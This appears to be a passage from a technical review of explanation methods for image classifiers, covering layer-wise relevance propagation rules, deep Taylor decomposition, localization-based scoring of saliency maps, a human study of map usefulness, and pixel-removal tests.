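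LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately, weighting them by α and β. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ gets 4 and h₂ gets −2. Neurons with no negative contributions, such as h₁, need an exception because the formula would otherwise double their relevance, so the table uses α = 1 and β = 0 for them. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign between the two terms and α + β = 1, which only reverses the sign of β. LRP-γ equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and gradually approaches z⁺ as γ grows.

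The w² and flat rules ignore pixel values, so they can give relevance to black pixels, which get none from the first five rules when black is coded as zero. For that reason, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used w² in the first layer of networks that play Atari games on a black background. The flat rule also blurs the map, because it spreads a neuron's relevance over its whole patch. Max-pooling layers usually send all their relevance to the strongest input, and the attention layers of transformers need their own rules.

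### When LRP is gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives exactly the same map as gradient times input, and LRP-ε approaches that map as ε shrinks. *Not Just a Black Box* noted this in 2016, and Ancona and colleagues proved it again later. The proof works backward from the network's output y and shows that every neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of y with respect to that activation.

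This is true at the top, where the relevance is y × 1. Suppose it is true of the neurons k in some layer, so that Rₖ = aₖ × ∂y/∂aₖ. A neuron that is off has no relevance to pass down, and it also blocks the gradient. If a neuron is on, its output aₖ equals the sum of its contributions, and that sum is the denominator in LRP-0. The two cancel:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) × aₖ × ∂y/∂aₖ = aⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖ × ∂y/∂aₖ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

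The sums cover the neurons that are on, and the last step is the chain rule. At the pixels, the result is gradient times input. If the network has biases and the denominator includes them, the cancellation still works, but the map's values no longer add up to the score.

The basic form of LRP has the same weaknesses as gradient times input, including the graininess caused by shattered gradients. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) leaves LRP-ε out of its results table because LRP-ε and LRP-0 had identical scores. Anything that LRP adds to gradient times input on a ReLU network must come from a large ε, from treating positive and negative contributions differently, or from the first-layer rules.

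DeepLIFT, introduced in *Not Just a Black Box*, propagates in the same way but divides up the change in the score relative to a reference input. With a black reference and no biases, its basic rule is the same as LRP-0. Suppose the reference is instead (0, 1), where h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. Moving to (2, 1) raises h₁ by 2 and h₂ by 1, so they contribute 2 and −1 to the change in y. Only x₁ has changed, so it gets both amounts and the map is (1, 0), the same map that integrated gradients gave for this baseline. The two methods can disagree in deeper networks because DeepLIFT compares only the start and end values of each neuron, while integrated gradients follow the path between them.

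### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a justification. A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and gradient at a nearby point. If the score is zero at that point, called the root point x̃, then

f(x) ≈ Σₚ (xₚ − x̃ₚ) × ∂f/∂xₚ

with the derivatives taken at x̃, and each term can serve as the relevance of one pixel. For a photograph of a building, the ideal root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out. Finding such an image for a whole network is hard. Bach and colleagues had already pointed out that a search near the photograph can end at an image that looks the same to a person, which makes the differences uninformative.

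Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats a neuron's relevance as its output times a constant, which makes root points easy to calculate. Each way of choosing a root point yields one of the rules. For example, the neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at each root point listed below.

| Root point | How it differs from (2, 1) | Split of h₂'s output | Rule |
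|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Both pixels are black | (2, −1) | LRP-0 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | Both are lower, x₁ by more | (1.33, −0.33) | LRP-γ with γ = 1 |
| (1, 1) | Only x₁, which has the positive weight, is lower | (1, 0) | z⁺ |
| (1.5, 1.5) | It is the nearest root | (0.5, 0.5) | w² |

Samek, Arras and colleagues argue in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a distant root point such as (0, 0) brings irrelevant factors into the map, and that LRP-ε and LRP-γ do better because their reference points lie closer to the data. The nearest root isn't always usable, however. For h₁ it is (0.5, −0.5), which a layer of ReLUs can't produce because its outputs are never negative. Montavon and colleagues therefore chose z⁺ for layers that receive ReLU outputs. The bounded-pixel rule comes from a similar search restricted to the permitted range of pixel values.

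They tested the first-layer rules on a small network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Most of the relevance fell on the correct digit. The w² maps were blurred and slightly misaligned with the strokes, while the bounded-pixel maps were well aligned. Some of that alignment probably comes from the image itself, since the bounded-pixel rule, unlike the w² rule, uses the pixel values.

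Sixt and Landgraf (2022) challenge this justification in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They point out that the expansion of a ReLU network is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. The standard rules don't enforce this. In a random network with three layers of ten neurons, every rule they tested produced some root points outside the region. Some of these points gave the same network output as the original input.

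Sixt and Landgraf proved that if the root points stay fixed as the input varies within its region, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root, which is close to the method it was meant to improve on. They also proved that if the root points vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any map. They conclude that there is no principled way to choose the root points, and quote a 2019 overview by LRP's developers that advises users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

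Relevance maps may still be right, but the theory isn't a reason to trust them. The case for any rule therefore depends on how its maps perform in tests.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule throughout the network. By about 2017, practitioners had begun to combine rules. They typically used LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output; z⁺, LRP-αβ or LRP-γ in the convolutional layers; and a special rule for the pixels. Samek and colleagues explain that the choice depends on how nonlinear each part of the network is. The few layers near the output are simple enough for a rule that stays close to the gradient. In a deep stack of convolutions, it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel helped or hurt the prediction, so they prefer a rule that favours positive contributions and in effect assigns relevance to groups of pixels.

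Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether mixing helps. For each map, they calculated how much of the positive relevance fell inside the object's bounding box. They used about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 50,000 from ImageNet, with a different network for each dataset.

| Method | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet | ImageNet, boxes up to a quarter of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
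| Mixed rules (α = 2, flat first layer) | 53.2% | 71.4% | 39.7% |
| Mixed rules (α = 1) | 53.9% | 69.0% | 34.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 47.0% | 71.0% | 31.2% |
| z⁺ in every layer | 40.3% | 69.9% | 30.6% |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 48.0% | 63.2% | 23.6% |
| Relevance spread evenly | 32.2% | 54.7% | 12.8% |

Mixing clearly helped on PASCAL VOC and on small ImageNet objects. Over all of ImageNet, the best mixture beat guided backpropagation by only 0.4 percentage points, and the mixture with α = 1 did slightly worse than z⁺ alone. Kohlbrenner and colleagues suggest that the gap on PASCAL VOC arises because its photographs often show objects of several classes, and LRP-αβ tends to mark all of them. The ImageNet photographs have boxes for one class only, so if a map marks whatever object is there, this lowers its score only a little.

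The comparison assumes that the networks relied mainly on the objects. To check this, the researchers covered either the box or everything outside it with the average colour, and the class score fell more when they covered the box. This supports the assumption on average, but it can't show how much any one prediction depended on the background. Several of the researchers, including Binder and Samek, had helped invent LRP.

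The right mixture of rules depends on the network and the task. LRP-ε works well for text, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), and LRP-αβ and LRP-γ suit convolutional layers better. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies having to adjust the settings for each dataset as the main problem with these rules, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses evolutionary search to choose the settings. Samek and colleagues see the many settings as an advantage where an objective measure of quality exists, because users can then tune the rules to it. If that measure is localization, though, a good match with objects after tuning is weak evidence about the network.

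Tuning of that kind could also have hidden the best-known discovery made with LRP. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that both recognised horses well. One was a neural network, and its relevance fell on the horse and rider. The other was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Its relevance fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision and hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the map was informative even though it missed the horse.

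### Clean maps that barely depend on the class

The z⁺ rule produces smooth maps that follow objects closely. The maps are smooth because the rule never subtracts anything, so it avoids the large opposing terms that make gradient maps grainy. They follow objects because, at each step, relevance goes mainly to inputs that are strongly active and have positive weights. In the lower layers of an image network, these inputs tend to be detectors of edges and textures, and an object usually has more of both than a blurred background.

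*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that z⁺ is a kind of gradient times input, computed on an altered network. This network keeps only the positive contributions to each neuron and multiplies them by a constant that restores the neuron's original output. In the example, y = h₁ − h₂ becomes y = ⅔h₁, which is still 2 at this input. Multiplying its gradient, (0.67, 0.67), by the input gives the z⁺ map. However, the altered network reacts differently from the original when the input changes.

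A clean map can highlight pixels that have no influence, because some LRP rules, as Sarpong and Commey note, assign relevance to inputs that don't affect the output. For example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) equals x₂ when pixel values are never negative, but at (2, 1) the z⁺ rule assigns two thirds of the relevance to x₁.

Excitation backpropagation gives the same rule but is defined through a random walk. The walk starts at the class neuron and moves down through the network, choosing each input with a probability proportional to its positive contribution. The map shows the probability that the walk ends at each input. In the example, the walk ends at x₁ with probability 0.67 and at x₂ with probability 0.33, which is the z⁺ map divided by the score. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) also treats excitation backpropagation as equivalent to using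 this rule in every layer.

The drawback appears when the same image has several class scores. Here are three that use the same two hidden neurons:

| Class score | Value | Gradient times input | z⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | 2 | (0, 2) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| h₁ − 2h₂ | 1 | (−2, 3) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| h₁ − 4h₂ | −1 | (−6, 5) | (−0.67, −0.33) |

Software normally rescales a map before drawing it. After rescaling, the first two z⁺ maps are identical, and the third is the same with its sign reversed. The classes differ only in how much h₂ lowers their scores, and z⁺ discards that information.

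A class with a positive weight on h₂ would get a different map in this small network. In a deep network, such differences fade because the positive-only shares of successive layers quickly converge to one fixed pattern. Sixt and Landgraf summarise an earlier proof of this convergence. Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" mark the same areas. Guided backpropagation also produced maps that barely differed between classes.

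Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, call the underlying problem "winner always wins", meaning that the most active neurons receive most of the relevance whatever the class. Bringing back negative weights does not necessarily help. When they propagated the relevance for "dog" separately through the positive and negative weights, the two maps were nearly the same. Subtracting one map from the other, as LRP-αβ does, then changes the amount of relevance more than its location.

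Maps can score well on localization despite this insensitivity. Samek and colleagues report that using the z⁺ rule in every layer scored better than mixed rules on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple geometric shapes. Sixt and Landgraf examined maps of this kind and saw no difference between the map for the correct answer and the map for a wrong one.

Mixing rules partly solves the problem. Using LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the top layers keeps the negative weights that separate the classes, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues got different maps for the dog and the cat with such mixtures. But Sixt and Landgraf argue that the convolutional layers below still produce a fixed picture, and that the upper layers can only brighten or darken regions of it. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 by 8 grid, the class affects the map only at that resolution. Guided Grad-CAM has the same limitation.

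Contrastive variants propagate relevance for the chosen class and for its competitors, scale the results to the same total, and subtract the competitors' map from that of the chosen class. Suppose the competitor in the example has the score h₂. Its z⁺ map, scaled to a total of 1, is (1, 0), and that of the chosen class is (0.67, 0.33). The difference, (−0.33, 0.33), favours x₂, as the gradient does. If the competitor's score is instead h₁ − 2h₂, the two scaled maps are identical and the difference is zero everywhere, because subtraction can only show differences that the propagation preserved.

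It also loses conservation, since the difference adds up to zero instead of the score, and it can mark the background. If the map for "dog" has 50% of its relevance on the dog, 30% on a cat and 20% on the grass, and the competitors' map has 35%, 50% and 15%, the difference is +15 points on the dog, −20 on the cat and +5 on the grass, though the grass may have nothing to do with dogs. Nam and Lee observed this problem in contrastive maps, where positive or negative relevance was scattered over unrelated areas.

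Nam and Lee's own remedy starts from a class-specific map much like Grad-CAM's and propagates its positive and negative parts down to the pixels. It scored better than earlier methods on several localization tests. The first quality they list as important in a map is "strong objectness", the ability to separate the main objects from the background, so the scores partly measure how well the method does what they designed it to do.

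## Scoring maps against boxes and outlines, 2013–2022

Researchers first scored saliency maps against object annotations because they wanted to find objects. Drawing a box around a dog takes longer than labeling the image "dog". If a classifier trained only on labels can also be used to locate the dog, nobody has to draw the boxes. This is called weakly supervised localization. A map succeeds at this task if it leads to the right box, whether or not it explains the classifier.

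Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in the localization part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. From each map they took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A segmentation program called GraphCut then used the colours of the two samples to sort the pixels into object and background, and the box was drawn around the largest connected patch of object pixels. They repeated this for the network's five most likely classes, and the entry failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry, which unlike theirs had learned from boxes, failed on 29.9%. The 2012 entry from Simonyan's group, which used older methods and had also learned from boxes, failed on 50.0%.

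The colour step was used because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. The step can then extend the marked area to the rest of the dog, so a good box doesn't show that the map itself covered the whole dog.

### The pointing game

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) proposed a score that needs much less processing. It uses only the pixel with the highest value in the map for a class known to be in the picture. If that pixel lies on any object of the class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for a class is the fraction of its maps that score hits, and the final score is the average accuracy over classes.

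The pointing game does not measure how much of the object the map covers or whether the classifier recognised the object. A map for "sheep" can therefore score a hit in a picture that the network would have labelled "dog".

The scores still depend on some processing. Zhang and colleagues enlarged every object by a margin of 15 pixels, to be fair to class activation maps, which are only 7 cells across. An object 30 pixels square becomes a target 60 pixels square, with four times the area. They also blurred the gradient, DeconvNet and LRP maps, which raised their scores slightly.

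Scoring also needs a rule for pixels that tie for the highest value. In the supplement to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), the maps often have such ties, and the program averages the positions of the tied pixels. If an image shows two sheep in a field, the average could land on the grass between them.

### Scores that use the whole map

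Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the object's mask covers 20 of them. A map with only positive values places 40% of its total on the object. Its highest pixel lies on the object, and so do 10 of its 20 highest pixels. The table gives the common scores for this map and the average scores of a map unrelated to the object.

| Score | Definition | This map | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the highest pixel is on the object | Hit | 0.20 |
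| Energy-based pointing game, or relevance mass accuracy | Positive value on the object ÷ total positive value | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | For an object of K pixels, the fraction of the K highest pixels that are on it | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Intersection over union (IoU), marking the 20 highest pixels | Pixels in both the marked region and the mask ÷ pixels in either | 10/30 = 0.33 | about 0.11 |
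| Outside-inside ratio (lower is better) | Mean positive value outside the object ÷ mean positive value inside | 0.0075/0.02 = 0.38 | 1 |
| Relative relevance | Object's share of the map's value ÷ object's share of the area | 0.40/0.20 = 2 | 1 |

*Score-CAM* (2020) introduced the energy-based pointing game for boxes, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* defined relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy for masks. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had already measured the share of positive relevance inside the box in 2019. The last two scores come from Lapuschkin and colleagues.

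Maps with negative values also require a choice about how to count those values. The "soft precision" in *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the energy score computed from absolute values. If a map's positive values total 6 on the object and 4 elsewhere, and its negative values total −4 on the object and −6 elsewhere, the score is 0.60 using the positive values alone and 0.50 using absolute values.

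The outside-inside ratio averages only over pixels with positive values, so it depends on how the value outside the object is spread. In the example, 60% of the map's value is spread over 80 background pixels. If the same 60% were concentrated on 20 of them, the ratio would rise from 0.38 (much better than chance) to 1.5 (worse than chance), while the energy score would stay at 0.40.

Computing IoU requires a threshold to turn the saliency map into a marked region. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tried 19 thresholds and kept the best one for each method. For weakly supervised localization, the usual rule is to draw the tightest box around the marked pixels and accept it if its IoU with the annotated box exceeds 0.5. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

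Scores for the same map can differ because they measure different things. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their heads, and a map marks the head exactly. The map gets a perfect energy score of 1, but if the head makes up 15% of the dog's pixels, its IoU with the whole dog is only 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues found this conflict in their own results. Their contrastive method, which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", did best in the pointing game on every network and dataset they tried. When they used the maps to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet photographs, its error rate was 57.0%, compared with 38.7% without subtraction. They explain that subtraction tends to leave only the most distinctive part of the object. This helps the map locate a point on the object but makes a box drawn from the map too small.

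### Chance, the centre of the image and object size

Zhang and colleagues also scored a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It hit the object 69.5% of the time on the PASCAL VOC photographs, where objects are often large and central, but only 27.7% of the time on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. LRP maps of the shallowest of their three networks scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC, slightly worse than the centre baseline.

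They therefore added a difficult subset of images in which the class covers less than a quarter of the picture and an object of another class is present. Even there, the centre scored 42.6% on PASCAL VOC and 19.4% on COCO, so chance is far from zero.

Dividing by the object's area, as relative relevance does, sets the chance level to 1 for objects of any size. But it also gives small objects a higher maximum score. An object that fills half the image can score at most 2, and one that fills 2% can score up to 50, so a few small objects can dominate an average. Dividing by area also doesn't remove the advantage of pointing at the centre, because it assumes that an object is equally likely to be anywhere in the image.

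The most revealing baselines for IoU are masks that ignore the image. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) included a mask that marks every pixel and one that marks none. On PASCAL VOC, the full mask had an IoU of 33.7%, which is the average share of the image that the objects cover. Grad-CAM scored lower, with 28.8% on one network and 30.8% on another.

Grad-CAM scored lower than a mask covering the whole image, partly because IoU was calculated without a threshold, so Grad-CAM lost points for its intermediate values. A mask set to 0.5 everywhere scored only 23.4%. Still, a reader who saw only the Grad-CAM figures could not know that marking the whole image does better.

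The empty mask scores well on pixel accuracy, the percentage of pixels that a mask correctly classifies as object or background, because most pixels are background. On COCO it scored 70.4%. None of the six attribution methods in the comparison scored higher on either network.

### From pointing to outlining

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, looked for the parts of an image that a network needs. For each of several mask sizes, their program searches for a smooth mask that keeps the class score as high as possible when everything outside it is blurred. The smallest mask that restores the original score is the "extremal" one.

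These masks are nearly binary and have no single highest pixel, so for the pointing game Fong and colleagues summed masks of four different areas and blurred the result. They used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller, so knowledge of the annotated objects influenced the maps. The table gives the accuracies for VGG16, a widely used convolutional network.

| Method | PASCAL VOC, all | PASCAL VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
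|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| DeconvNet | 67.5% | 44.2% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 56.9% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 77.1% | 56.6% | 39.8% | 32.8% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9% | 66.5% | 49.7% | 44.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 49.0% |
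| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 76.1% | 51.5% | 45.9% |

On the full PASCAL VOC set, the gradient scored only 7 percentage points higher than the image-centre baseline. Extremal perturbations scored highest on PASCAL VOC, and Grad-CAM scored highest on COCO.

The ranking of methods also depends on the network. On the deeper ResNet-50, contrastive excitation backpropagation's score on PASCAL VOC rose from 79.9% to 90.7%, narrowly passing Grad-CAM's. Such small differences are weak evidence of which method is best, and a comparison in 2026 found that box scores saturate. Grad-CAM's coarse grid barely lowers its box score, because its map can peak in the right place without following the object's outline.

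*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method designed to follow the outlines of objects. It computes integrated gradients once from a black baseline and once from a white one, so that dark pixels can also receive attribution. A separate program divides the image into regions of similar colour and texture six times, at different scales, and widens each region by 5 pixels to include its edges. This gives many overlapping regions. XRAI then starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the region with the highest average attribution per pixel. Regions added earlier are ranked as more important.

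Averaging pixel values within each region can change which region ranks highest. Suppose one region has pixel values of 3, −1, 2 and 0, and another has 5, −5, 4 and −4. The second region contains the highest pixel, but its average is 0, so the first region, with an average of 1, is added to the mask first.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared saliency maps with object masks on ImageNet. One of their scores, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random object pixel ranks above a random background pixel, so chance is 0.5. In another test, which needs no annotations, they started with a blurred image, sharpened the highest-ranked parts first and measured how quickly the class probability recovered.

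| Method | AUC against masks | Recovery, ResNet-50 | Recovery, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.749 | 0.720 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that the two kinds of test rank the methods similarly, and suggest using their recovery test where no masks are available. But the gaps between methods differ greatly across the two tests. XRAI clearly beats Grad-CAM on object masks but is nearly level with it on recovery. Much of XRAI's lead on masks probably comes from the segmentation program, which follows edges in the photograph without using the classifier. Grouping pixels into regions also helped with recovery, where XRAI scored far higher than integrated gradients, the method it is built on.

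Stalder and colleagues trained a second network to produce the masks. This "explainer" learns to keep the parts of an image that the classifier needs for the correct labels and to hide the rest. The classifier should be as uncertain as possible when given only the hidden parts. The training objective also favours small, smooth masks with sharp edges. The explainer is trained without object outlines, though its design is a standard one for segmentation.

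The paper concludes that its attributions approach object segmentation. The masks look sharp, but their overlap scores are modest. On PASCAL VOC, the explainer's IoU was 38.0% for VGG16 and 34.2% for ResNet-50, against 33.7% for marking the whole image. On COCO, it was 31.6% for VGG16 and 27.4% for ResNet-50, against 29.6% for marking the whole image.

Stalder and colleagues' adapted version of Real-Time Image Saliency, an earlier learned method, had the highest IoU for VGG16 on PASCAL VOC, 39.9%. But its masks barely distinguished between classes. When everything outside the "cat" mask was hidden in photographs of cats, the classifier's average probability for "cat" was 73%. With the "dog" mask, it was still 59%. For Stalder and colleagues' own explainer, the figures were 61% and 6%. IoU did not reflect this difference because it was calculated after merging the masks for all the classes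 present in an image.

Another weakness of a learned explainer is that a sharp outline of a cat could partly reflect what the explainer itself has learned about cats. Once trained, it produces masks from the image alone, without running the classifier. It also learns from the correct labels, whether or not the classifier predicted them. But Stalder and colleagues report some masks that include context, such as the tracks under a train, which suggests that the classifier shaped them too.

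### Equal tuning

Weakly supervised localization had meanwhile become a field of its own. Class activation maps tend to mark only the most distinctive parts of an object, so newer methods trained the classifier differently to make the maps cover more of it. Some hid parts of the training images so that the network had to learn from the rest of the object. Papers reported steady gains from these methods.

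Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, suspected that the gains came from tuning. The methods were supposed to learn without boxes, but researchers had used boxes to choose thresholds and other settings. They gave each method the same small set of annotated images for tuning, separate from the test images, and the same number of attempts to find good settings. The five newer methods then showed no major improvement over the original class activation maps. Training a localization model directly on the small annotated set worked better than all of them.

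They also argued that labels alone can't define the task. Ducks usually appear on water, and their feet are often out of sight, so water can be better evidence for "duck" than feet are. When it is, no threshold on the evidence will keep the feet and leave out the water. This is a problem for drawing a box around the duck, but a saliency map that ranks the water above the feet may still describe the classifier accurately.

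### When a correct map misses the horse

The clearest case of this problem is the Fisher vector classifier from the previous section, which recognised some horse photographs by their source tag. A correct map for those photographs would highlight the tag rather than the horse, but an incorrect map that highlighted the horse would score well on every measure in the table of scores.

The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, and the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on it did not show in accuracy scores. Lapuschkin and colleagues report an average precision (a standard measure of classification performance) of 80.5% on horses for this classifier and 81.6% for the neural network they compared it with. The difference is not statistically significant.

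To find such habits without looking at every map, they grouped the relevance maps of all the horse photographs by similarity. The groups revealed four strategies of the Fisher vector classifier, which relied on the horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, or hurdles and other riding equipment. Only the maps that highlight the horse and rider would score well against a box around the horse.

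The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. It treated boats that covered the water as evidence against "boat", and it predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on dry land. The neural network used the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat".

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the outside-inside ratio to compare the two classifiers, with LRP as the attribution method for both. They took a high ratio as a sign that a classifier relied on context. The ratio was generally lower for the neural network, except for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together. Nam and Lee later used the same ratio to grade attribution methods, counting a high value against the method. Using the ratio to judge a classifier requires trusting the attribution method, and using it to judge a method requires knowing what the classifier uses.

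Edits to the image sometimes show that a network relies on the object. A saliency map that falls elsewhere has then probably failed, so localization scores are useful in these cases, particularly for catching errors such as a reversed sign. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked for this reliance by covering the object and then the background and comparing the drop in the class score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network mostly used the objects, but when they grouped its saliency maps for aeroplanes, they found that it sometimes relied on the padding that made the photographs square. This padding was usually plain blue because it repeated pixels from the edge of the sky. Changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this strategy when they looked through the maps by hand earlier.

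High accuracy isn't enough to establish the condition either, even when researchers design the images themselves. In one experiment in *AttributionLab*, the objects that determined the label appeared both in the centre and at the edge of the image. A network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. Scoring its maps against all the objects would have penalised a method for correctly ignoring the centre. (Later tests, such as the grid pointing game, try to control where the evidence is.)

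Localization scores are also better for detecting bad maps than for ranking good ones, because a less accurate map can score higher. Suppose a network gets 70% of its evidence from the object and 30% from the background, in a setting simple enough for those figures to have a clear meaning. An accurate map would then have an energy score of 0.70. A map that scores 0.95 looks better but leaves out most of the background's influence.

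### Do higher scores mean more helpful maps?

Even a map that explains a network imperfectly could be useful if it helped people decide when to trust the network. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw photographs with a label and confidence score from the classifier ResNet-34, and judged whether the label was right. Depending on their group, participants also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, the three most similar training images from the predicted class, or a map from a salient-object detector, which highlights the most prominent object without using any information about the classifier.

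A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, altered slightly to make the classifier fail. One experiment used photographs from all of ImageNet, while the other used only photographs of dogs and asked participants to judge the breed.

| What participants saw with the label | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
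| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences among the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, so maps of the classifier gave no clear advantage over maps that ignored it. On images of dogs, participants who saw extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than those who saw only the classifier's confidence.

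The results for maps were better on ordinary photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence threshold alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and adding a map raised this to as much as 88.8%. The salient-object maps also helped, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier. On ordinary dog photographs, people with or without maps did worse than the threshold alone.

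Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three localization scores for the maps: the pointing game, IoU and weakly supervised localization. All three scores correlated poorly with accuracy. The comparison covered few methods, partly because the researchers had dropped plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, whose maps looked too noisy to be useful in a pilot study. A wider range of maps might have shown a stronger relationship.

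One possible explanation for the weak link is that Nguyen and colleagues could compute the scores only on correctly classified photographs, because a box exists only for the true class. If the classifier labels a parrot "lorikeet" and the photograph contains no lorikeet, there is no box to compare with the map for "lorikeet". The scores therefore leave out the misclassified photographs, where a person most needs help from the map.

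## Testing maps by removing pixels, 2015–2026

Researchers can test a map without any annotation by removing the pixels it ranks highest and running the network again. If the class score falls sharply, the network probably depended on those pixels. The test also works when the network's label is wrong, so it covers the misclassified photographs that localization scores leave out.

Testing a map by removing pixels also doesn't penalise it for marking context, an advantage that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko stress in *RISE* (2018). Samek, Binder and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). An 8 contains all the strokes of a 3, so part of the evidence for "3" is the empty space on its left, which a mask of the digit leaves out.

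### Removal and the gradient

In the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (2, 1), y is 2 and the gradient is (0, 2). Removing a pixel here means setting it to zero. Without x₁, y is 1 − 0 = 1, a drop of 1. Without x₂, y is 2 − 2 = 0, a drop of 2.

Removing x₁ halves the output, although its gradient is zero. As x₁ decreases, its effects on y cancel out until x₁ reaches 1. Below that, h₂ is off and y falls with x₁. Both results are correct, because the gradient describes only small changes and removing x₁ is a large one.

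The two drops add up to 3, more than the whole output, because the effect of each pixel depends on whether the other is present. Shapley values, from game theory, account for this by averaging each pixel's effect over every order in which the pixels could be added to a black image. If x₁ comes first, it adds 0 and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1 and x₁ then adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, which add up to 2.

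### Perturbation, deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the map. They overwrote the top square with random colours, recorded the class score f, and went on to the next square until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Their measure is the average drop over these L = 100 steps, which they then averaged over all images:

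AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. LRP, the researchers' own method, produced the largest drops on all three image collections, followed by the DeconvNet. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, gradient maps did worse than replacing pixels in a random order. The researchers suggest that the classifier's local behaviour was unreliable there because its training images came from another collection. Replacing pixels with random colours is also a large change, so the test suits maps that measure contribution better than maps that measure sensitivity.

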